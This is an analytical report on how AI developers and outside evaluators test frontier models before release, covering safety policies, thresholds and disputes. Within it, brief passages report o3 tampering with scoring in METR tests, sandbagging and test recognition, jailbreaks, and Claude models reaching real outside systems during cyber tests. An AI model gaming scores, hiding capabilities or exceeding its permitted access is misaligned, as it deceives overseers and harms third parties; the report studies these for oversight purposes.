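Google's dispute was about the label on a release. The company made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to the public on 25 March 2025. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called it Google's most intelligent model and reported that it led LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers, by a significant margin. Google did not publish a model card at the time, which is its equivalent of a system card.

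Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the lack of a report with promises Google made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. The White House pledge called for a report on each major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, including the results of adversarial tests. Google's own description of Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that the model met the conditions for such a report.

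Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was forthcoming. It didn't answer the reporters' questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British one. All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, which relays a TechCrunch interview, adds that Google used experimental releases to gather feedback and planned to publish the model card when the model became generally available. But the article also notes that Gemini 2.0 Flash was already generally available and had no card either, so the experimental label can't fully explain the delay.

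Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after launching the model. The card said that the company would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the models became generally available, and would report separately on dangerous capabilities. Google also called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, called the document "meager" on X. He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or that it might have finished them and withheld the results until the full release. Under either explanation, the public was using the model before outsiders could check the results. The company's statements support the second explanation, but the card contained too little evidence to rule out the first.

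Google had some reason to delay a long report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, since an experimental model may change within weeks. But the experimental label didn't limit the harm the model could do. By mid-April, people could use it through two Google services, and the company was making it widely available to American university students. A rule based on the number of users and what they can do with a model would have required the safety results earlier. Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India raised the same problem.

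Bankston also worried about the plan for one full report per model family. Google might then publish no separate results for versions with extra training in subjects such as coding or cybersecurity, even though those versions can behave very differently from the original model.

### Days instead of months

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who said the company should have become more cautious as its models improved.

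OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its testing more efficient. In The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, Heidecke says the company has found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. But automation saves less time on answers that only an expert can judge.

The comparison with GPT-4 is partly misleading because it uses calendar time rather than working time. The outside experts on GPT-4 each worked at most about 40 hours, which would fit into one week. But testers would lose the time between sessions to think of new attacks and learn from other testers, and OpenAI would have less time to fix what they found. If a tester discovers a serious fault on Thursday and the launch is on Monday, the company has to delay the launch, release a hurried fix or accept the risk.

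METR tested o3 and o4-mini over 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card, while The Decoder reported three weeks. Both would be correct if OpenAI counted only working days. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its task attempts. In one task, which involved speeding up a piece of software, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments.

A short test can therefore find something important, but it may still understate what a model can do. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR cautions that it used only simple supporting software and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. Development may be speeding up, but that doesn't give outside experts more time to test. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its AI agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers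 work.

### Testing an earlier version

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI sometimes tested checkpoints and then changed them before release. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

According to OpenAI's system cards, METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3, and red-teamers tested several that were nearly final. OpenAI gave the outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, and it ran a last set of automated tests on the candidates itself. In November 2025, OpenAI said its testing normally includes giving outside organisations early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards.

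Whether earlier test results still apply to a released model depends on what changed after the tests. OpenAI improved o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, between a nearly final checkpoint and the release. Among other changes, the released version was better at following instructions and required formats. OpenAI judged these changes small enough that the results of its earlier severe-risk tests still applied, and it ran other safety tests on the release version.

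The American and British government institutes, US AISI and UK AISI, also tested a version of o1 and had trouble with its formatting and its use of software tools. They warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many tests, and they made no claims about other versions. If bad formatting is what stops a model from completing a cyberattack, fixing it could make the model more dangerous. Nobody has shown that this happened with o1, but the institutes' warning suggests that a developer can't judge the risk of a change by how minor it sounds.

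A developer could run the same automated tests on the checkpoint and the final version. If the scores differed by more than a limit set in advance, experts would retest the affected areas. A cyber specialist might then need two days with the final model instead of two weeks.

### Which faults more expert hours would cure

More expert hours would directly address only the shortage of testing time.

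| Fault | Clearest example | Would more expert hours help? | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | The "experimental" label on Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, if the class determines whether experts test the release at all | Classify by ability, safeguards and number of users |
| Too little time | The short tests of o3 | Yes, if they come before the launch | A minimum test period, with time for repairs |
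| Different version | The changes to o1 after its severe-risk tests | Partly, if experts test the final version | Automated comparison, then expert tests where scores differ |
| Overridden finding | The GPT-4o update | Seldom, though more work could make a vague doubt specific | A written rule for when testers' doubts block a launch |

A hypothetical example shows how weaknesses in testing combine. Suppose a company plans 100 releases that each contain a serious fault. It sends 80 of them to experts, and in 72 of those the fault is already present in the version they test. The experts find the fault in 60% of those 72, or about 43. The company acts on half of these findings, so it stops about 22 of the 100 releases.

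Now suppose the company doubles the expert hours, and the second set of hours catches 60% of the faults the first set missed. The experts then find 84% of the faults they could find, up from 60%, and the number of releases stopped rises from about 22 to 30. If they found all of those faults, the number would rise only to 36, because the company would still ignore half their findings. If the company kept the original hours but acted on every finding, it would stop 43.

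The numbers are invented, and a company whose testers had only two days might gain far more from extra time. Acting on every finding would also delay some harmless releases, because some findings would be false alarms. A company could estimate how often that happens by recording each doubt its testers raise before a launch and checking a few months later whether users ran into the problem.

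## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: tests triggered by capability gains and elapsed time

The disputes over GPT-4.1 and the GPT-4o update were partly about whether a new version differed enough from an old one to need new tests. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had tried to settle that question in advance. Each published a rule that it would test its models again after a capability gain of a set size or a set number of months of improvements. Both have since dropped the numerical threshold for capability gains and rely more on their own judgement.

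### A fourfold gain or six months

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, divided testing into two stages. A preliminary assessment checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. If it was, Anthropic had to do a new comprehensive one, ideally within about a month.

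A model counted as notably more capable if it met either of these conditions:

- Automated tests in areas relevant to the risks showed at least a fourfold gain in "effective compute".
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Without such an order, a model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

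Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms, which let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer calculations. If a new model has K times the effective compute of an older one, it performs as well as the older model would have with K times as much training compute.

Suppose the older model scores 50 on coding and science tests, and each doubling of its training compute would add 5 points. A fourfold increase is two doublings, so it would raise the score to 60. If the new model scores 62, its 12-point gain equals 2.4 doublings, or 2^2.4 ≈ 5.3 times the effective compute. That is enough to require a comprehensive assessment, even if Anthropic only doubled the actual compute and better algorithms produced the rest of the gain.

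If the new model scored 58 instead, its effective compute would be only about three times that of the old one, short of the fourfold gain that calls for a comprehensive assessment. An error of two points on the test could therefore decide whether experts examine the model. Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

The rule guarded well against a series of small updates because it compared each model with the last comprehensively assessed model. Three updates that each multiplied effective compute by 1.7 would together multiply it by about 4.9, so the third would require a new assessment. If Anthropic had compared each version only with the previous one, none of the three updates would have required an assessment.

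Anthropic defined effective compute to describe a model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from huge amounts of data. The measure therefore leaves out what the model gains from later fine-tuning, better prompts or software that lets it use tools. Anthropic had no good way to measure those gains, so it also used six months of elapsed time as a trigger for testing. Elapsed time is a crude substitute, since a developer might improve a model's abilities greatly in six weeks or hardly at all in a year.

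The first version of the policy set the period at three months. Anthropic (2026) explains that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late because its staff wanted more time to draw out the model's abilities. In October 2024, it extended the period to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. A team that must test every three months has less time to improve its methods between rounds.

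The first version also included a safety buffer. Tests were meant to flag a model while it was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. Testing was repeated after each fourfold increase, so the model would still be below that level when the next test was due. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it couldn't confidently predict how a model's abilities would grow over that range. From October 2024, it asked staff for informal forecasts instead.

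### Where experts came into the assessment

For a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to describe the likely ways someone could misuse the model and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills that misuse would require. It had to try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out those skills, using versions of the model without safety training. It also had to forecast how far the results might improve before the next round of testing.

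None of this specified how many virologists or security researchers should take part, or for how long. Anthropic had to consider findings from outside organisations only "when available". It could therefore comply with the timetable while using very different amounts of expert time on different models.

The policy explicitly required red-teaming once a model needed the protections Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include stronger filters against misuse and better security against theft of the model. Red-teamers had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. But the policy did not specify the hours of testing, the level of access or the pass mark. Anthropic argued that a sensible pass mark would depend on factors such as how quickly it could detect and fix a jailbreak. It promised to review and reapprove the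 safeguards at least once a year.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence was good enough. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, but they didn't need approval from either.

### Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025, received a comprehensive assessment. In one experiment described in Anthropic's system card, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

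This didn't prove that the model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to make such a weapon, which was the capability threshold. But under the policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had ruled out this capability for every earlier model but decided that it no longer could for Opus 4, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections.

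Opus 4.1 followed on 5 August, 75 days later. Anthropic judged that the model met neither condition for a new comprehensive assessment, but still ran a smaller set of automated tests and kept the ASL-3 protections.

This was a reasonable way to save expert time. Opus 4.1 already had the safeguards that a finding of danger would have required, so testing the same threshold again could have changed little. It was more useful to ask whether the model was close to the next threshold, substantial help to a state weapons programme, and a modest update was unlikely to have brought it that close.

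However, both conditions measured growth in ability. A new version can be easier to jailbreak without being any better at biology, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Anthropic's rule had no equivalent trigger for weaker safeguards, apart from the yearly review and whatever the company's monitoring picked up.

### What replaced the fourfold rule

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy on 24 February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover all publicly available models, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The information in a report can be up to 30 days old when the report is published.

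Anthropic doesn't publish a risk report with every release. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of any newly released model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model that only its own staff use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

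The new policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number, so a measurement can't show that Anthropic has broken the rule, as it could under the fourfold rule. Version 3.4 also replaces the new round of tests required by version 2.2 with a published analysis. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the risks and to report its evaluations, including those by outsiders "as appropriate", but the policy doesn't specify when it must bring experts back. The policy also allows Anthropic to analyse similar models together.

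One advantage of the new approach is that a risk report covers how people use a model, how well its safeguards work and what could go wrong inside the company, none of which depends on the model's effective compute. The report must also describe changes to safeguards since the last one, so a weakened filter should come to light even if the model's abilities haven't changed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, assesses an unreleased system called Model 2 alongside Mythos 5 and describes how the company monitors its staff's use of its models. It also lists several ways its conclusions could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

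Anthropic's own specialists draft each risk report, and other employees criticise it. The company usually seeks comments from outside experts too. At least 200 employees must be able to read the final report without redactions, so they could notice if the public version left out something important.

Anthropic must get a full outside review in only two situations. One is when the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, which it has had the power to do since April 2026. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They have 30 days to comment and can publish their disagreements, but they can't block a release, and the model may have been in use for months by the time they finish.

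### Who may stop a release

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on risk reports and on any release plans that depend on them. The policy doesn't cover disagreements between them. The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs explicit approval from both bodies only when its case relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk already posed by other companies' models.

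The circumstances in which Anthropic promises to delay have narrowed. Under version 2.2, it had to restrict a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards until those safeguards, or temporary ones of equal strength, were in place. Version 3.4 commits it to delay in two cases, both of which involve models capable of automating AI research:

- Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
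- All its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic doesn't yet match them.

Anthropic defends this change by arguing that a careful company that stops alone may leave AI development to less careful ones. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so, but outsiders can't hold it to pausing because it has only promised to consider it.

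The policy also refers to a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for better safeguards. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out, Anthropic says missing these goals would reflect poorly on the company, but it doesn't treat them as hard commitments. Missing one therefore doesn't stop a release.

### The biology finding for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. According to the Opus 5.5 system card, the model has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's names for two levels of danger in chemistry and biology.

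CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

CB-2 concerns new weapons. The definition in version 3.4 describes a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates of leading universities. Without advanced AI, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world to develop and use a new weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for that specialist from start to finish.

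Anthropic had treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, and Opus 5.5 performed at a similar level, so the CB-1 finding was fairly easy. Anthropic reached its CB-2 conclusion because Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the whole set of evaluations and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in the earlier model.

No single test could have produced this conclusion. Earlier in the year, Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.6 on biology with the usual mix of automated virology tasks, trials in which people worked with the model's help, and expert red-teaming. The evaluations also included a red-teaming exercise with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body.

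Automated tests could support the claim that Opus 5.5 differed little from Mythos 5.1. But they can't show that either model is below CB-2 unless someone has first worked out what scores a model would get if it could replace a world-class specialist.

Experts can judge whether a piece of work would succeed in practice. In Anthropic's biology exercise, graders estimated that people without AI would need 8.4 working days to reproduce the reports that participants wrote with Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A test of speed alone would have made the model look much more dangerous than a test of whether the plans would work.

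Anthropic's staff then had to decide which weaknesses were serious enough to rule out CB-2 and how much weight to give each kind of evidence. A model might be very good at designing a molecule but fail to identify a plan that can't work. Whether that failure rules out CB-2 depends on whether the team using the model would notice the problem, which neither a benchmark nor a transcript can establish. Outsiders could therefore check the staff's judgement less than any other part of the finding.

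Comparing each model with the last one can miss gains that build up over several releases. If each of five releases closed a tenth of the distance between Mythos 5.1 and CB-2, each would differ only modestly from its predecessor, but together they would close half the distance. Naming the weaknesses helps to guard against this, because the company can check whether a later model still has them. The baseline was also uncertain, since Anthropic had called the CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 in June much less clear than for earlier models. The definition of CB-2 can change too, as it did in May 2026, when Anthropic revised it two weeks before releasing Mythos 5.

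Anthropic did not use its CB-2 finding to loosen protections, so a mistake in that finding would have mattered less. It gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For a model that reaches CB-2, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of biological uses. That sounds similar, so classifying Opus 5.5 as CB-2 would probably have changed its safeguards little.

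The rest of the system card shows why a test of dangerous abilities isn't enough to decide whether a new version needs more scrutiny. When tested as an agent without the released product's extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. In long conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. A surveillance expert might have had more reason than a virologist to test Opus 5.5, although the policy's thresholds are in virology.

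### What the outside test added

Outside organisations also tested Opus 5.5 before its release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two of them, Frontier Design and METR, and notes that the model was the company's first release since calling for a slower pace of AI development.

METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model (METR, 2026). METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks related to AI research. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

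Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold (3 × 3). At twice that speed, two years of progress would fit into one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

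Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers and that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. It said external testing was consistent with this. That testing offers limited support, because METR explicitly did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policy, and it described its evaluation as preliminary. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication, though METR approved the final text and received no payment.

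A red team can't observe most of what this threshold covers. Determining whether research at Anthropic has doubled in speed requires the company's internal records over many months. In ten days with the model, a red team can see what it does on difficult research tasks, which is useful but narrower evidence. Anthropic has since pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

### When a test becomes too easy

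A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Suppose an old model answers 48 of 50 questions correctly and a new one answers 49. The new model might be barely better, or it might be able to solve problems far harder than any on the test, and the score would be the same in both cases.

Automated tests become less useful as models improve and saturate them, which is also when developers need the tests most. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, provided the model made a full attempt and the testers used it well. But a high score on an easy test doesn't prove that the model has the ability. Once models score highly, developers can therefore no longer clear them with automated tests alone and need someone to interpret the results.

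By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which was then the threshold for AI research. But Anthropic admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are fully saturated, that the company is "going on vibes" and that it shows no sign of fixing the problem. He accepts the reasoning that if Mythos 5 didn't cross a threshold, a roughly similar model probably doesn't either, but he says Anthropic should still confirm that a faster model at half the price is no more dangerous. An attacker with a fixed budget could make twice as many attempts with it.

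Anthropic openly relied on this kind of comparison in the Opus 5 system card. It reasoned that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed, and showed no new worrying traits. Yet Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5 looked slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology. A small lead in one field may not matter, but it shows why a developer should compare models in each dangerous field before using one model's tests in place of another's. OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1 had the same weakness.

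A developer whose tests are saturated can write harder ones. This takes experts' time, but software can then run the new tests on every later model. The new tests may also become saturated within a few releases. A trial in which people work with the model takes longer to saturate because it measures what they achieve in a realistic task, but the developer has to repeat it with new participants for each important model.

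The developer can also stop trying to prove that the model is safe and just add the protections. Anthropic did this with Opus 4 in biology, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT agent. Anthropic did something similar with AI research. Starting with Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, without first establishing that the model had crossed the threshold.

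But precaution gets more expensive at each level. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic suggests that a developer whose model can help create new biological weapons would probably need security against far stronger attackers than ASL-3 covers. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet those recommendations on its own. If the next set of protections is too expensive to adopt just in case, the developer has to decide whether the model needs them, and expert judgement becomes decisive.

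Few people are qualified to make that judgement about CB-2. If the world has 300 specialists of the kind the threshold describes, a panel of ten would include about 3% of them, and other AI companies might want the same people in the same month.

Suppose a decision depends on the judgment of twelve specialists, and nine conclude that the model can't replace someone like them while three think it can. If the company reports only that the model is below the threshold, readers can't tell this result from a unanimous one. The company could collect a written opinion from each specialist before the group discusses the model, then publish the count, even if it had to keep the reasons secret. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to explain its reasoning but not to publish such a count.

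### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Like Anthropic, the company defined dangerous levels of ability, which it calls critical capability levels. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Google's compute interval was larger than Anthropic's (sixfold versus fourfold growth), but its calendar interval was shorter than the six months that Anthropic adopted later that year. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's illustration, effective compute would take about 7.6 months to grow fourfold and 9.8 months to grow sixfold, so the calendar deadline would usually have come first at both companies. If growth accelerated to 81 times a year, a fourfold gain would take less than four months, and Anthropic's compute rule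 would require a test before its calendar rule did.

A model can become dangerous between periodic tests without anyone noticing. To guard against this, Google set a warning level, which it later called an alert threshold, below the level at which a model is dangerous. The gap between the two levels is the safety buffer. A model that passes the alert threshold isn't necessarily dangerous yet, but it might become so before the next round of tests.

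Suppose a model would be dangerous at a score of 80, and scores have been rising by 5 points a month. A model could gain 15 points in the three months between tests, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 65. If progress doubled to 10 points a month, a model scoring just under 65 could pass 80 before the next test. The developer could lower the threshold to 50 or test every six weeks. The framework allows both responses if faster progress makes the gap between the threshold and the dangerous score too small.

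In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. The company said it would test cyber abilities more often and speed up its work on safeguards. The test result, rather than a fixed schedule, determined how soon the testers had to return. This directs scarce experts to the field where the risk is growing fastest.

This only works if the developer knows roughly how fast the model is improving and progress is fairly steady. If an ability appears suddenly, as when a model learns to combine several software flaws into one attack, the score could jump past the buffer. Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer partly because it couldn't make such predictions confidently.

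The second version of Google's framework, published in February 2025, removed the stated testing intervals. Google instead intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional increase in ability. The third version, from September 2025, ties testing more closely to releases, with a risk assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model and another for a later version with meaningful new abilities or a material increase in performance.

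Linking assessments to releases is sensible for a company that releases models frequently, because a release can't fall between scheduled tests. But Google decides which updates count as "meaningful" or "material." Under the 2024 version, an outsider who knew the dates of two rounds of tests could have counted the months between them.

### Comparing the written rules

The frameworks can be compared by what they state about repeated testing.

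| Developer and date | Gain in ability | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold effective compute | Three months of improvements |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold effective compute | Six months of improvements |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Significantly more capable" model, which requires a published analysis | Risk report every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold effective compute, as an aim | Three months of fine-tuning, as an aim |
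| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meaningful new abilities or a material gain in performance | No fixed interval |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | For smaller updates, an unexpectedly large gain | No fixed interval between Deep Dives |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each framework a percentage for every criterion and combines these into a weighted total. It also records a quotation or other reason for each of the 780 scores.

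Anthropic scored highest, with only 34%, and the AI company Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The study predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's score doesn't reflect the 2026 changes. The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, which suggests that most frameworks could improve considerably using existing methods.

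Most companies in the study scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks through open-ended red-teaming. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without such a limit, it is hard to work out how often to test, because the right interval depends on how bad it would be to miss something between tests.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also found that companies often give themselves discretion with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and that some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. Anthropic's change log records the move from three months to six and the reason for it, so readers can disagree with the decision. When a company removes a number without explanation, outsiders can't tell whether it found a better method or wanted more freedom.

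The scores are based on documents, so a company that tests its models every week but never mentions it would get no points for testing frequency, while one that promises weekly tests and skips them could score well. The researchers acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, that they checked whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement.

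Anthropic reported that in its first year under the policy, it finished one round of tests three days late. It also broke its own rules in two ways that checking the schedule wouldn't reveal. It left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step, and it didn't design the tests in one field around the sixfold buffer. The company judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. The delay probably mattered least, since a test that is on time but underestimates the model can give false assurance for the next six months.

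Outsiders know about these lapses because Anthropic reviewed itself and published the results. The current policy also requires a third party to check about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether it reached the right conclusions about its models.

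## Outside testers: government institutes, contractors and embedded assessors

The third party that checks Anthropic's procedures each year can do much of its work from documents, but outsiders who test a model before its release need access to the model, which only the developer can give. Government institutes get early access under voluntary agreements, and private evaluators get it under contracts that limit what they may publish. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI started programmes for embedded assessors, small outside teams that work inside the company and study how it trains and monitors its models.

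### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the two institutes as voluntary. A voluntary agreement gives an institute no legal power to demand a model or delay a launch. The developer also decides when to hand over the model, and so how long the institute can test it before release.

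The institutes may see more than one version of a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outsiders had tested early and final versions of o3, and it named both institutes among the organisations it worked with.

The two institutes ran their first joint test in 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. They tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cybersecurity and software development, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. They compared it with the previous Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

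The upgraded Sonnet completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts but only 36% of those at apprentice level. That drop shows roughly the limit of the model's ability, and an average over all the tasks would have hidden it. In biology, the model did worse than human experts on research questions. It beat the experts in some cases when the institutes gave it bioinformatics tools, which analyse data such as genetic sequences, so a test without those tools would have led to a more reassuring conclusion.

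The institutes also found jailbreaks that produced answers the safeguards should have blocked, as earlier researchers had with other models. A developer can respond by strengthening its safeguards, but under a voluntary agreement it can also go ahead with the launch.

Some government testing continues after a launch. In July 2025, CAISI got early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how the system worked, then red-teamed the released version while people were already using it. The team found two previously unknown security flaws that could, under certain conditions, have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made them useless to attackers, but found on further analysis that attackers could still exploit the flaws.

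### Who pays private evaluators, and what they may publish

OpenAI chooses its private evaluators and offers all of them compensation, either in money or in free use of its models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some decline the compensation, and no payment depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to judge a model leniently, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract may still be reluctant to displease OpenAI.

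Some of these evaluators run their own tests. For GPT-5, they studied deception, cyberattacks, laboratory planning and long tasks the model carried out alone. Several could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which can reveal sandbagging that would not be visible in the answers.

Others review OpenAI's methods instead of repeating its tests. Before it released gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI estimated what a malicious user could do by fine-tuning it for dangerous tasks. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside reviewers. It changed its final procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. Such a review can catch a badly designed experiment and costs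 much less than repeating it, but the reviewers have to trust that the company ran the experiment as described.

OpenAI also asks subject experts for structured opinions. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts worked through biological scenarios they devised, using a version of each model that didn't refuse requests, and scored how much it would help someone with their expertise and how much it would help a novice. Experts can spot a missing practical step that a fixed set of questions wouldn't cover. Their scores for novices are guesses, since no novices took part.

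OpenAI's evaluators need its written approval to publish anything about this work. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular. But the contract excerpts it has published don't limit its review to those two grounds.

One excerpt also treats as confidential anything an evaluator produces with a model or snapshot that isn't public on the planned date of publication. If an evaluator finds a serious fault in a May snapshot and OpenAI releases a later one in June, the evaluator would still need permission to describe the fault after the launch, because the May snapshot never became public. Under an excerpt from another agreement, most confidentiality ends after two years, but by then OpenAI may have replaced the model several times.

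METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access to models and free use of them. It can afford this because donors fund it. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments over six months of 2026. METR still needs a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model.

METR has also objected to overstatements of its early work, saying that people should not consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It tested both models under confidentiality agreements, without enough access for a proper evaluation, and nobody had formally expected the results to affect the release.

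By 2026, METR could publish criticism of a company that was still giving it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and wording, and because people have difficulty judging how much AI helps them.

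### When the test itself causes harm

Outside testing can harm people who have no part in it. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* attributes this to a configuration problem in a third party's test environment that let the models reach outside systems. Anadolu Agency reported that the models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April.

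The models were running without their normal cybersecurity safeguards, as is usual in a capability test, so the test environment was the main protection for everyone else. If the environment leaked, a model that still refused harmful requests might do little damage, but one that no longer refuses and has been told to carry out an attack may treat any computer it can reach as part of the exercise.

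Anthropic halted its external cyber tests and announced on 31 August that it was changing its controls. The case suggests a developer should check an evaluator's environment before handing over a model without safeguards. For instance, it could run an ordinary program there and see whether the program can connect to an outside machine. The contract should also name the person who watches the test and can stop it, or each side may assume the other is watching.

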